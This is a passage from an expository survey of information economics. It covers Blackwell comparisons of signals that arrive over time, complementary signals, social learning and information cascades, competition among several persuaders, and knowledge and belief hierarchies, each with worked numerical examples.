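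Sufficiency without this robustness can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the clerk still switches the manager's reading one time in four before passing it to the analyst, but does not show the manager the result. The manager's reading is sufficient for the analyst's because the switching is independent of the state. If both then receive a report on whether the analyst's reading is correct, the analyst knows the state for certain. The manager's confidence in her own reading rises from 0.9 to about 0.96 if the analyst's reading is correct, and falls to 0.75 if it is wrong.

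### Signals that arrive over time

An agent who acts more than once has her own later signals as another source of information. Whitmeyer and Williams define a dynamic signal as a sequence of signals, one for each period, in which each refines the one before, so the agent never forgets. One dynamic signal strongly dominates another if it is at least as valuable in every dynamic decision problem, whatever other dynamic signal the agent also observes. They prove that strong dominance holds if and only if the first dynamic signal satisfies the reveal-or-refine condition relative to the second in every period.

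The proof follows the static one. As long as the better-informed agent's signal has not revealed the state, she knows the other agent's reading in each period and can copy the other's actions. If her signal does reveal the state, she has taken the same past actions as the other agent, and nobody can do better from then on. Conversely, if the condition fails in some period, then by the static theorem some agent prefers the other signal in a problem where only that period's action matters.

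The result is simpler than the corresponding 1996 result by Eitan Greenshtein for an agent with no other sources. The dynamic version of garbling does not reduce to a separate condition for each period, and Whitmeyer and Williams call it relatively impenetrable.

They adapt a case from Greenshtein to show why. State R has a prior probability of 4/5. A safe action pays 1 in state L and 0.9 in state R, and a bold action pays 0 in L and 1 in R, so the agent should take the bold action only if her belief in R is above 10/11. Two sources have independent errors, a stronger one with accuracy 3/4 and a weaker one with accuracy 2/3. The agent sees one source immediately, then either acts or pays a cost c to wait and see the other.

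Two readings of r raise her belief in R to 24/25, and every other pair leaves it below 10/11. So if the first reading is l, she should take the safe action immediately. If it is r, the second reading could change her decision.

| | Stronger source first | Weaker source first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first reading is r | 13/20 | 3/5 |
| Belief in R after a first reading of r | 12/13 | 8/9 |
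| Highest cost at which she waits after r | 4/195 | 7/180 |
| Expected payoff before the cost of waiting | 283/300 | 283/300 |

If c is below 4/195, or about 0.0205, she waits only after a first reading of r, whichever source comes first, and takes the same final actions in both orders. The orders differ only in how often she waits. Since R is the likely state, the more accurate source yields r more often, so she waits with probability 13/20 if the stronger source comes first and 3/5 if the weaker one does. She therefore prefers the weaker source first. At c = 0.02, her payoff is about 0.9303 with the stronger source first and 0.9313 with the weaker source first.

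The gap is small, but it is enough to break the ranking. The stronger source is Blackwell more informative than the weaker one in the first period, and the agent can have the same information in the second period either way. But the stronger source fails the reveal-or-refine condition because its errors are independent of the weaker source's errors. After any reading from it, both readings from the weaker source remain possible in each state. If each of its cells lay inside one of the weaker source's cells, the agent could wait exactly when an observer of the weaker source would.

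For agents with no other sources, one sequence can be better than another in every problem where payoffs add up across periods, without being better in every dynamic problem. Whitmeyer and Williams show that the two rankings agree for agents who may have other sources, because the problem they use to prove the converse depends on a single period's action and is therefore additive. A strongly dominant signal also remains at least as valuable partway through, after any readings that it and the other source could have produced.

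### Complements and substitutes

In the examples so far, a second source changes which signal an agent prefers. It can also change how much she would pay for a given signal. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two signals complements if, in every decision problem, each is worth at least as much to an agent who has the other as to one who has neither. They are substitutes if the inequality runs the other way in every decision problem. In symbols, with V for the value of a decision problem under the signals named, two signals are complements when

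V(both) − V(second) ≥ V(first) − V(neither).

An encrypted message and its code are complements, since neither is useful alone. The signals β and ρ are complements in the same way, with β as the code that determines which state each cell of ρ stands for. Two advisers who work from the same material and always agree are substitutes, as are the 0.7 source and its copy.

Moving terms across the inequality gives V(both) + V(neither) ≥ V(first) + V(second). In one lottery over information, a fair coin decides whether the agent sees both signals or neither. In a second lottery, the coin decides which one of the two signals she sees. The signals are complements exactly when the first lottery is Blackwell more informative than the second, and substitutes when the reverse is true. Börgers and colleagues use this to turn any question about complements into an ordinary Blackwell comparison.

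Many pairs of signals are neither substitutes nor complements. Two independent readings of accuracy 0.7 are worth 0.090 together to the investing firm and 0.0425 each, so the second adds slightly more value than the first. For another firm, which gains 1 from investing in state L and loses 1 in state R, one reading is worth 0.2 and the second adds nothing. When the readings agree, this firm does what it would have done after the first, and when they conflict, its belief returns to 0.5 and it is indifferent between investing and not.

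Börgers and colleagues consider two states and two signals, where each signal has two realizations and is informative alone. They show that the signals are complements if and only if their meaning can reverse, meaning that some realization of each signal alone raises the probability of a state above the prior, but the two realizations together lower it below the prior. In an example they take from Dow and Gorton, one analyst learns whether a company's lead engineer is about to leave and start a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's technology is likely to work. The news is good if the technology is likely to work and the engineer stays, or if it is unlikely to work and the engineer leaves. The other two combinations are bad news.

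Two weak sources can be valuable together in this way. Take two signals of accuracy 0.6 whose l cells are

l = L × [0, 0.6] ∪ R × [0, 0.4] and l′ = L × [0.4, 1] ∪ R × [0, 0.4].

A reading of l from either signal alone raises the probability of L from 0.5 to 0.6. Two readings of l occur with probability 0.2 in state L and 0.4 in state R, so together they lower the probability of L to 1/3. Conflicting readings occur only in state L, and two readings of r occur only in state R. Each signal alone is worth nothing to the investing firm, because 0.6 is below its threshold, but the pair is worth 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.275. The same arrangement with accuracy 0.7 fails the test, because two readings of l leave the probability of L at 0.57, still above the prior. With more states or more realizations, a form of meaning reversal is often necessary for signals to be complements, but not sufficient.

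In the same two-state setting, two signals can be substitutes without being perfectly correlated. Roughly, the condition is that after certain readings of one signal, the other adds nothing.

A signal can also lose its value on its own without becoming a worse supplement. *Selling supplemental information* describes a signal that reveals the state whenever the buyer's own source would lead her to the wrong action, and otherwise sends a single message confirming that her action is right. For a buyer who has the 0.7 source and has to guess the state, this signal has three messages: "the state is L, not R", "the state is R, not L" and "no correction". Without the 0.7 source, it would still reveal the state 30 percent of the time. Merging the two corrections into one message leaves only a report on whether the 0.7 source is correct, which is worthless alone but still reveals the state to a buyer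 who has that source.

### When the other source is other people's behavior

In the reveal-or-refine theorem, the agent's other source stays the same whichever signal she has. But if she learns from the actions of people with the same kind of signal, changing the signal also changes the other source. For example, online shoppers see both a product's description and how many people have bought it, and changing the description changes what they can infer from the sales figures.

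*Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) models an infinite sequence of agents who have the same payoff function and act one after another. Each agent gets her own reading, drawn independently from the same experiment, and sees all earlier agents' actions but not their readings. One experiment is more socially valuable than another if it gives every agent at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem, whichever equilibrium arises under each experiment. The first agent has nobody to learn from, so a more socially valuable experiment must be Blackwell more informative.

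The converse fails, as a case built on their example shows. Suppose a good and a bad state are equally likely, and investing pays 0.3 in the good state and −0.7 in the bad one, so agents invest only if their belief in the good state is at least 0.7. Experiments P and Q have these likelihoods:

| Reading | P, good state | P, bad state | Q, good state | Q, bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the state is good | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
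| Inconclusive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Proof that the state is bad | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Q is a garbling of P, since it turns one third of the proofs of a good state into inconclusive readings. After an inconclusive reading, the first agent's belief that the state is good is 0.67 under P and 0.75 under Q, so she invests after such a reading only under Q. Her expected payoff is 0.09 under P and 0.08 under Q.

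Under Q, however, a refusal to invest proves that the state is bad, so the second agent learns everything useful about the first agent's reading. Under P, a refusal could also follow an inconclusive reading. If the second agent's reading is inconclusive too, she does not invest, but she would if she knew that both readings were inconclusive, because her belief would then be 0.8. Her expected payoff is 0.126 under P and 0.136 under Q, and all later agents are also better off under Q.

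P can be less socially valuable than Q even when it is written as a finer signal. Suppose P's proof of a good state is split into two cells, with lengths of 0.4 and 0.2, and Q merges the smaller one with the inconclusive cell. Each agent's own signal under P then includes all the information she would get from it under Q, but her predecessors' choices reveal less. According to Sato and Shimizu, if agents could see earlier readings instead of earlier actions, the Blackwell more informative experiment would always be more socially valuable.

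They show that P is more socially valuable than Q exactly when agents who have P and see only their predecessors' actions do at least as well as agents who have Q and see all their predecessors' readings. If P has finitely many realizations and Q is not uninformative, P can meet this condition only if, for each state, some realization of P proves that state is the true one. A source that is right 99 percent of the time is therefore not more socially valuable than one that is right 51 percent of the time. With the first source, agents in some decision problems end up ignoring their own readings and copying their predecessors, which economists call an information cascade.

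This result depends a good deal on the definition, which compares the worst equilibrium of one experiment with the best equilibrium of the other. Sato and Shimizu's proof gives agents several copies of each action with identical payoffs. In one equilibrium, agents reveal their readings by which copy they choose, and in another their choice among copies reveals nothing. They also consider a weaker ranking, which requires the better experiment to be better only in some equilibrium, but even this is strictly stronger than Blackwell's order.

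Sato and Shimizu obtain a positive result using experiments that reveal the state with some probability and otherwise show nothing. Then an agent who learns the state acts on it, and anyone else does best to copy the person before her. The outcome is the same as if everyone could see all earlier readings. If an experiment of this kind lies between P and Q in Blackwell's order, P is more socially valuable than Q. When Q is the 0.7 source, it is enough that P reveals each state with probability at least 0.4 when that state is true. The 0.7 source joined with the reversed signal just meets this requirement. Sato and Shimizu do not know whether the condition is also necessary in general.

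If only the payoffs of agents very far down the line matter, any experiment that has some chance of proving each state when it is true is at least as good as any other, in every decision problem and every equilibrium. By this standard P and Q tie, because agents eventually learn the truth under both.

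## Several designers with unrestricted signals

An agent's other information can come from someone who wants to influence her. In the investment problem, the government could leave the firm at a belief of 0.645 because nobody else supplied evidence. If an opponent of the project can also publish evidence, the firm will combine the two signals, and the government must account for this when choosing its own. Gentzkow and Kamenica built the rich signal space to study this kind of rivalry.

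### The game

Two or more senders share the receiver's prior and have no private information. They simultaneously choose signals, and each can choose any signal in the rich signal space at no cost. Chance then determines the state and the noise. The receiver sees every sender's choice and learns which cell of each signal occurred, so in effect she observes the join of all the signals. When her posterior is μ, sender i's expected payoff is v̂i(μ), defined as for a single sender.

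The outcome of the game is the distribution of posteriors that the join produces. Gentzkow and Kamenica study pure-strategy equilibria, in which each sender picks one signal without randomizing and no sender would gain by switching while the others keep theirs. As with a single sender, the outcomes stay the same if each sender sees his realization privately and decides what to tell the receiver, as long as he can always prove what he saw.

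### What one sender can change

Suppose the other senders' signals together produce the distribution of posteriors τ′. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that sender i can turn τ′ into another distribution τ if and only if τ is at least as informative as τ′ in Blackwell's sense.

A designer cannot produce a distribution of posteriors less informative than the one the other designers' signals produce together, because the join of his signal with theirs refines theirs. To reach a more informative distribution τ, he splits the cells of the others' join until the resulting signal produces τ, which is always possible in the rich signal space, and chooses that signal as his own. Since it refines the others' join, a receiver who observes every signal learns exactly what his signal tells her, and her distribution of posteriors is τ.

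For example, suppose the other sender uses the 0.7 source, and sender i wants the receiver's posterior on L to be either 0.9 or 0.1. He cuts l and r as follows:

| Piece | Length in state L | Length in state R | Posterior on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of l | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| Rest of l | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| Part of r | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.9 |
| Rest of r | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.1 |

He can merge the two pieces that lead to 0.9 and the two that lead to 0.1. The result is a two-cell signal with accuracy 0.9, and a receiver who sees it learns nothing more from the 0.7 source.

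A sender whose errors had to be independent of the 0.7 source could not do this. A realization with likelihood ratio k would change the receiver's odds on L from 7/3 to 7k/3 after l, and from 3/7 to 3k/7 after r. The odds after l would therefore always be 49/9, or about 5.4, times the odds after r, whereas the odds he wants, 9 and 1/9, differ by a factor of 81.

### Coincident beliefs

Gentzkow and Kamenica call a belief μ coincident for sender i if v̂i(μ) = Vi(μ), where Vi is the concavification of v̂i. Vi(μ) is the most the sender can get by splitting μ into other beliefs, so μ is coincident when he gains nothing by giving more information to a receiver who holds that belief. Certainty about the state is coincident for every sender because it cannot be split.

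The main result is that, with two or more senders, a Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors is a pure-strategy equilibrium outcome if and only if every belief in its support is coincident for every sender.

The condition is necessary. Suppose the receiver sometimes reaches a belief μ that is not coincident for sender i. Then some way of splitting μ would raise his average payoff. He can therefore gain by adding information that splits μ this way whenever she would have held it and leaves her other beliefs unchanged, so the original signals were not an equilibrium.

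To see that the condition is sufficient, take a distribution τ whose beliefs are all coincident for every sender. By the splitting lemma, some signal π produces τ. Suppose every sender chooses π. If one of them switches, the others' signals still reveal which cell of π has occurred, so the switch can only split the beliefs in τ further. No such split raises his payoff, because those beliefs are coincident for him.

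A single sender could replace π with something less informative, because no other sender would be providing a copy of it. This is why a government acting alone does not reveal everything, even though 0 and 1 are both coincident for it. With several senders, full revelation is always an equilibrium outcome. We can find all the others by working out each sender's coincident beliefs separately and keeping the beliefs they all share, without solving for best responses.

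### The investment problem with an opponent

Suppose the second sender is an opponent who gets 1 if the firm does not invest and 0 if it does. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the receiver has a unique best action at every belief, but the firm is indifferent at a belief of 0.645. Breaking ties in the sender's favor no longer works, because the two senders want opposite actions. Suppose instead that an indifferent firm invests, whoever supplied the evidence.

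The government's payoff is below its concavification only between 0 and 0.645, so its coincident beliefs are 0 and everything from 0.645 up. The opponent's payoff is 1 at beliefs below 0.645 and 0 at or above it. Its concavification is 1 up to the threshold and then falls in a straight line to 0 at a belief of 1, so the opponent's coincident beliefs are 1 and everything below 0.645.

Only 0 and 1 are on both lists, so full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome. The firm invests half the time and earns 0.275 on average, compared with zero if either sender acts alone. If the firm instead stayed out when indifferent, 0.645 would move from the government's list to the opponent's, but the lists would still share only 0 and 1.

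To see why other outcomes fail, suppose the government uses the signal it would choose if it were the only designer, which leads the firm to a belief of 0 or 0.645. The opponent can add a signal that splits 0.645 into 0.64 and 1. The added signal identifies a few good projects with certainty and leaves the firm just short of investing in the rest, so the probability of investment falls from 0.775 to about 0.011. The government could respond by splitting 0.64 into 0 and 0.645, raising the probability to about 0.769, but the opponent would then want to split 0.645 again. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) found that two competing senders in a laboratory revealed more than a single sender did, but not everything.

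If a second government that also wants investment replaces the opponent, both governments have the same coincident beliefs, which are 0 and everything from 0.645 up. Every distribution over these beliefs that averages to 0.5 is then an equilibrium outcome. For example, each q from 0.645 to 1 has an equilibrium in which the firm's belief ends up at 0 or q and the firm invests with probability 0.5/q. At q = 1, both governments reveal the state and get investment with probability 0.5, although both would prefer the 0.775 they would get at q = 0.645. Neither can change this alone, because the other's signal already reveals the state.

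Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that this prediction is unappealing. They note that if Blackwell's order ranks two equilibrium outcomes, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much. If the senders settle on the least informative equilibrium, the predicted beliefs are 0 and 0.645, as with one government. *Non-Competing Persuaders* (Wu, 2017) studies senders who all want the same action but must use independent tests. There, too, some equilibria always give the decision maker a gain, while a single sender would give her none.

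### Three ways to increase competition

Because a game can have many equilibrium outcomes, Gentzkow and Kamenica compare sets of outcomes. Set A is weakly more informative than set B if each outcome in A is at least as informative as some outcome in B, and each outcome in B is at most as informative as some outcome in A. A is no less informative than B if it is not strictly less informative in this sense. Since Blackwell's order does not rank many pairs of outcomes, some results hold only along chains, which are sets of outcomes in which the order ranks every pair.

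| Change | Result for the set of equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|
| Senders compete instead of colluding | No less informative than the set of collusive outcomes, and strongly more informative along chains |
| Others join a single sender | No less informative than before, and weakly more informative along chains |
| Others join two or more senders | Weakly more informative than before |
| Two senders' preferences diverge | Weakly more informative than before |

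An outcome is collusive if no other outcome makes some sender better off without making another worse off. "Strongly more informative along chains" means that if a collusive outcome is at least as informative as an equilibrium outcome, then each is both collusive and an equilibrium. This holds because any sender who preferred the more informative outcome could have moved to it alone.

Each belief that arises in equilibrium must be coincident for every sender, so adding senders to a group of two or more either shrinks the set of equilibrium outcomes or leaves it unchanged. Full revelation is always an equilibrium outcome.

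Gentzkow and Kamenica give two senders the payoffs f + bg and f − bg, where f is a shared interest, g is a point of conflict and b measures how far the senders' preferences diverge. Neither sender gains from a particular split of a belief exactly when the average loss on f is at least b times the size of the average change in g. If this holds for some b, it holds for every smaller b. A belief that is coincident for both senders under strong conflict is therefore also coincident under weak conflict, so the set of equilibrium outcomes shrinks as b grows.

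Their example adds a defense attorney to the prosecutor's trial, in which the judge has a prior of 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above. If the prosecutor and the defense attorney care only about the verdict, they end up revealing everything. In another version, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge must decide whether interrogators obtained the confession legally or through torture. Both attorneys also want to avoid helping a terrorist organization, which will use anything the trial reveals to plan its training. If they put weight c on this concern, with c between 4 and 25, the beliefs coincident for both are those that are at most 1/2 − 1/√c or at least 1/2 + 1/√c.

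At c = 4, the attorneys can leave the judge only with a belief of 0 or 1 in equilibrium. At c = 16, they can leave the judge with any belief of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. A prosecutor acting alone at c = 16 would split the prior into posteriors of 0.25 and 0.5 and win a conviction 20 percent of the time. The least informative equilibrium between the attorneys splits it into 0.25 and 0.75, and the judge convicts 10 percent of the time.

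Complete opposition between senders does not quite guarantee full revelation. If two senders' payoffs add up to zero but both are linear in the receiver's belief, neither cares what she learns, and every outcome is an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if the payoffs of some group of senders add up to zero and at least one member's payoff is nonlinear between every pair of states. In equilibrium, no member can gain from splitting the receiver's belief. Since the payoffs add up to zero, no member can lose from it either, so all are indifferent to every split. Nonlinearity rules out this indifference unless the receiver is certain of the state.

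These comparisons apply only to outcomes that Blackwell's order ranks. Among unranked outcomes, competition can leave the receiver worse off. In one example, the state has a horizontal part, left or right, and a vertical part, up or down. The receiver gets 1 for matching the vertical part, plus 0.01 for matching the horizontal part or two thirds of 0.01 for choosing the middle. Two senders with identical preferences each get 1 if she chooses the middle and matches the vertical part.

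Either sender alone, or both in collusion, would reveal the vertical part and leave the receiver unsure of the horizontal part, which gives her a payoff of about 1.007. But there is also an equilibrium in which both senders reveal only the horizontal part. She then never chooses the middle, so neither sender gains by revealing more, and her payoff is 0.51.

### When a sender cannot match the others

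Gentzkow and Kamenica (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2011) asked how much of this depends on unrestricted signals. They call the available signals Blackwell-connected if, whatever the other senders choose, each sender can move alone to any feasible outcome that is more informative than what the others reveal. This property holds for the rich signal space, for a setting where each sender can choose any partition of Ω without noise, and for one where each can run as many independent repetitions of a single test as he likes.

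In "Competition in Persuasion", Gentzkow and Kamenica consider two or more senders and a unique collusive outcome. They prove that this outcome cannot be more informative than a pure-strategy equilibrium outcome, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if the available signals are Blackwell-connected. The "only if" part allows senders any preferences over distributions of posteriors. The paper leaves open whether a weaker condition would be enough if preferences must come from a receiver's actions.

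An example with two drug companies shows what can go wrong. Each company's drug works for a given consumer with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half of the consumers always buy the drug that is more likely to work, and the other half buy it only if it works with probability above 0.5. Each company can reveal whether its drug works for each consumer, or say nothing. The table gives the market shares, with company 1's first.

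| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company does better by saying nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both reveal information about their own drugs. The signals are not Blackwell-connected, because neither company can provide information about the other's drug. If each could also test its rival's drug, it would want to publish the result, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

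A cap on the amount of evidence can have the same effect. Suppose one firm sells genetically modified food and a rival sells unmodified food. Safety research helps the first firm more than it hurts the rival, but each can run studies only up to some maximum precision. A cartel would have both firms run the most precise studies they could, but when the firms compete, only the first runs any.

The result on adding senders requires that signals be Blackwell-connected and that every sender have access to the same signals. Suppose that senders run independent repetitions of a test, and that each can choose only how many of his own to run. Sender 1's first choice is a total of zero, sender 2's is a total of one, and both rank a total of two second. With only these two senders, any equilibrium has more than two repetitions. If a third sender who is indifferent to the total runs two, the others can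 do no better than add nothing, so a total of two becomes an equilibrium.

*Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes models in which senders reveal information about a common state from models in which each sender reveals information only about his own state. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies rivals who each disclose the quality of their own proposal. In the unique symmetric equilibrium, each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure becomes full only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

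### Randomized choices and independent evidence

Even in the rich signal space, the lemma can fail when senders choose their signals at random (mixed strategies). The sender who turned the 0.7 source into a source of accuracy 0.9 had to know where l and r were in order to cut them. If the other sender picks at random among several arrangements, one set of cuts may not suit them all. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, constructed examples in which adding a sender leads to a loss of information when senders use mixed strategies, when they cannot correlate their signals freely, or when they move one after another.

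Requiring senders' signals to be independent hinders full revelation less when their interests are completely opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) assumes that signals are independent given the state and that the senders' payoffs sum to zero. With two states, every equilibrium fully reveals the state unless all the senders are indifferent among all outcomes. With more states, every equilibrium is fully revealing if, for each pair of states, some sender's payoff is nonlinear in beliefs between the two.

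The investment problem shows how this works without correlation. Suppose the opponent uses the 0.7 source. The government can choose an independent signal that is always "good" in the good state and is "good" with probability 0.236 in the bad state. After "good", the firm invests even if the opponent's source points to the bad state, because its belief is exactly 0.645. The probability of investment is therefore 0.618. The opponent would have done better by fully revealing the state, which would have held that probability to 0.5. The same reasoning applies whenever the opponent's signal sometimes leaves the firm uncertain, because the government can make its good news strong enough to outweigh that signal.

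Ravindran and Cui find that the effect of competition is ambiguous when payoffs are far from zero-sum. Even with opposed senders, competition can leave the receiver less informed if the choice of signals is narrow enough. In one example, each of two senders can stay silent, use a fairly accurate signal or use a nearly useless one. Either sender alone would move the receiver's belief from 0.5 to roughly 0.25 or 0.75. When they compete, both use the nearly useless signal, and her belief stays between about 0.47 and 0.53. But senders don't need access to every independent signal for a single receiver to learn enough to take her best action. For almost all opposed preferences, it is enough that each sender can repeat an informative test any number of times or reveal the state outright.

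All of these models assume that no sender can reduce the information that another reveals, which requires the receiver to know who sent what. *Babel* (Kwiek, 2025) drops this assumption. The receiver sees one message, drawn at random from those sent, and cannot tell who sent it. If the 0.7 source supplies half of the messages and a sender who picks l or r by coin toss supplies the other half, a message of l raises the firm's belief to only 0.6, and the firm never invests. Kwiek finds that when senders' preferences over the amount of information differ, one may add noise while the other reveals more and more to compensate, until one of them can go no further. When the senders' preferences are completely opposed, an equilibrium may reveal nothing.

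A receiver can also influence what senders reveal by committing in advance to how she will act on their reports. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), senders do not all observe the same truth. For any prior, the receiver can commit to a randomized rule that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium and gives her the highest payoff possible.

### Senders who move in turn

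Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, let senders choose their signals one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. The last sender splits any belief if he gains by it. The sender before him therefore considers only beliefs that the last sender would not split, and so on back to the first. Any equilibrium outcome can also arise with the first sender supplying all the information and the others adding none. In the investment problem, the government and its opponent still reveal everything, whichever moves first.

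In other cases the order in which the senders move matters. Suppose the prior is above 2/3 and sender 1, acting alone, would split the receiver's belief into 1/2 and 1. Sender 2 would split any belief between 0 and 2/3 into those two endpoints, which sender 1 dislikes. If sender 2 moves last, sender 1 avoids 1/2 and splits the prior into 2/3 and 1, so the receiver learns less than from sender 1 alone. If sender 2 moves first, the senders reveal everything.

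Li and Norman prove that, for almost all preferences, adding a sender at the start never makes the outcome less informative, and that no pure-strategy equilibrium of the simultaneous game is less informative than the sequential game's outcome. Both results ignore information that would not change which actions the receiver takes in which states. They also find that giving a sender an extra turn before his last one doesn't change which beliefs survive, although an extra turn at the very start can let him choose among them. They suggest that the rounds of rebuttal in trials and debates must have another explanation, such as limits on how much a single argument can convey.

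### Finding an equilibrium

With unrestricted signals, a theorist can test a proposed outcome by checking, for each sender and each belief, whether the sender would gain from splitting that belief. Each check is a single-sender problem, which a linear program can solve when the states and actions are few enough to list. This test doesn't work when the senders' signals must be independent. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that even finding one sender's best response to another is then NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Each result of the other sender's signal leaves the receiver with a different belief, so the responding sender has to design one signal that persuades, in effect, many different receivers. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

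Some equilibria are still easy to construct. If the receiver has a unique best action in every state, the senders can jointly reveal that action even when each has only a few messages. With three senders and 100 actions, ten messages each are enough, because any two senders can identify the action and the third cannot stop the receiver from learning it. This equilibrium is ideal for the receiver but often poor for the senders. Hossain and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the senders' payoffs and used it to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to their own signal. Some of the equilibria they found were better for the senders than full revelation.

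## What signals say about other agents' knowledge and beliefs

With several senders and one receiver, the outcome depends only on the receiver's posterior, which she forms from the join of the senders' signals. When several agents observe different signals and care about one another's actions, each agent also has to judge what the others have seen. She can do this from how her cells overlap with theirs.

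### Knowledge and common knowledge

An event is a set of pairs (ω, x). "The state is L" is the event L × [0,1], and "the manager has read l" is the cell l itself. An agent knows an event E at a point if the cell she observes there lies entirely inside E, because E then holds at every point she still considers possible. The points at which she knows E form another event, the union of her cells inside E, which other agents may or may not know.

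Suppose a manager sometimes learns that the state is L, and writes to an analyst whenever she does. He replies if he gets her message, and she confirms his reply if it reaches her. Any message may get lost. In state L, the manager learns the state if x is at least 0.2, her message arrives if x is at least 0.4, the reply arrives if x is at least 0.6, and the confirmation arrives if x is at least 0.8. In state R nobody learns or writes anything. The manager's cells are

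R × [0,1] ∪ L × [0, 0.2), L × [0.2, 0.6) and L × [0.6, 1],

and the analyst's are

R × [0,1] ∪ L × [0, 0.4), L × [0.4, 0.8) and L × [0.8, 1].

The table shows who knows what in state L.

| x | Manager knows L | Analyst knows L | Manager knows that he knows | Analyst knows that she knows that he knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
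| 0.6 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.8 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even in the last row, the manager can't tell whether her confirmation arrived. One more message would settle that, but its sender wouldn't know whether it got through.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. It proves that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge. An event E is common knowledge at a point if and only if the cell containing that point in the meet of the two people's information partitions lies inside E, so there is no need to check the endless list.

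The reason is that each cell of the meet is a union of cells of every agent's signal. Whenever such a cell occurs, everyone knows that it has, so everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) calls such an event self-evident. If the meet's cell containing the actual point extends outside E, a chain of overlapping cells leads from that point to some point outside E. Each link in the chain connects two points that one agent cannot tell apart, so a statement like "she knows that he knows that she knows E", with one level for each link, is false.

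In the example, the manager can't tell x = 0.9 from x = 0.7, the analyst can't tell 0.7 from 0.5, the manager can't tell 0.5 from 0.3, and the analyst can't tell 0.3 from state R. The meet therefore has a single cell, and L is never common knowledge. If someone instead announced L in front of both whenever x was at least 0.2, then L × [0.2, 1] would be a cell of both signals and so of the meet.

The join, by contrast, describes what the agents would know if they pooled their signals. The manager and the analyst would both know L whenever x was at least 0.2. Two agents who have the 0.7 source and its copy would learn nothing by talking. If the second agent had the reversed signal instead, neither agent's reading would be common knowledge at first, but talking would sometimes reveal the state. (Some authors order partitions the other way and swap the two names.)

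### Beliefs about another agent's belief

Agents are seldom certain of what others have seen, so describing only what they know leaves out much of what they believe about each other. An agent's first-order belief is her posterior over the state. Her second-order belief is a joint probability distribution over the state and the other agent's first-order belief.

Suppose the first agent has the 0.7 source and the second has one of the three second signals from earlier, all of accuracy 0.7. In every pairing, each agent's belief in L is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. After reading l, the first agent divides her probability as follows.

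| Other agent's belief in L, and the state | Copy | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, state L | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.7, state R | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.3, state L | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3, state R | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Probability that the other saw l′ | 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Average of the other's belief | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

With the reversed signal, reading l makes her more confident of L and leads her to expect the other agent to doubt it.

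A signal that is uninformative about the state can still be informative about another agent's beliefs. *The Large Space of Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Peski and Renault, 2019) gives an example in which the state is L or R and the first player's signal amounts to β, the report on whether x is below 0.5. If x is below 0.5, the second player's signal reveals the state when it is L and leaves him giving each state a probability of 0.5 when it is R. If x is at least 0.5, the reverse holds. The first player always gives L a probability of 0.5, but she knows from β which state the second player would recognize.

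Such differences can reverse the right action. Gensbittel and his coauthors consider a game in which two equally likely states determine what the second player pays the first:

| | State L, column 1 | State L, column 2 | State R, column 1 | State R, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Bottom row | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first player chooses the row and knows the state. If the second player knows it too, he chooses column 1 in state L and column 2 in state R. Her best replies are then the top row in L and the bottom row in R, and she gets 0. If he knows nothing about the state, she should instead choose the bottom row in L and the top row in R, which earns her 0.2 on average whichever column he picks.

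Second-order beliefs are not always enough either. In another information structure for the same game, the first player has two readings after which she should choose different rows. Yet after either reading she thinks the states are equally likely, believes that her opponent thinks so, and believes that he believes that she thinks so.

### Belief hierarchies and types

A belief hierarchy continues this sequence indefinitely. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* starts from the set of states, X0. A first-order belief is a probability distribution over X0. A second-order belief is a distribution over X1, the set of pairs of a state and the other player's first-order belief. Each further step adds the other player's beliefs of the next order.

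Nobody needs to write these sequences down, because signals generate them. If an agent observes the cell s, the probability she gives to state ω together with the other agent's cell t is

μ0(ω) λ({x : (ω, x) ∈ s ∩ t}) / p(s).

Summing over all cells t gives her first-order belief. For her second-order belief, the theorist groups the other agent's cells by the posterior they lead to and sums within each group. For her third-order belief, the theorist groups them by first-order and second-order beliefs together, and so on. With finitely many cells, the groups stop splitting after finitely many rounds. Cells that still share a group have the same belief hierarchy.

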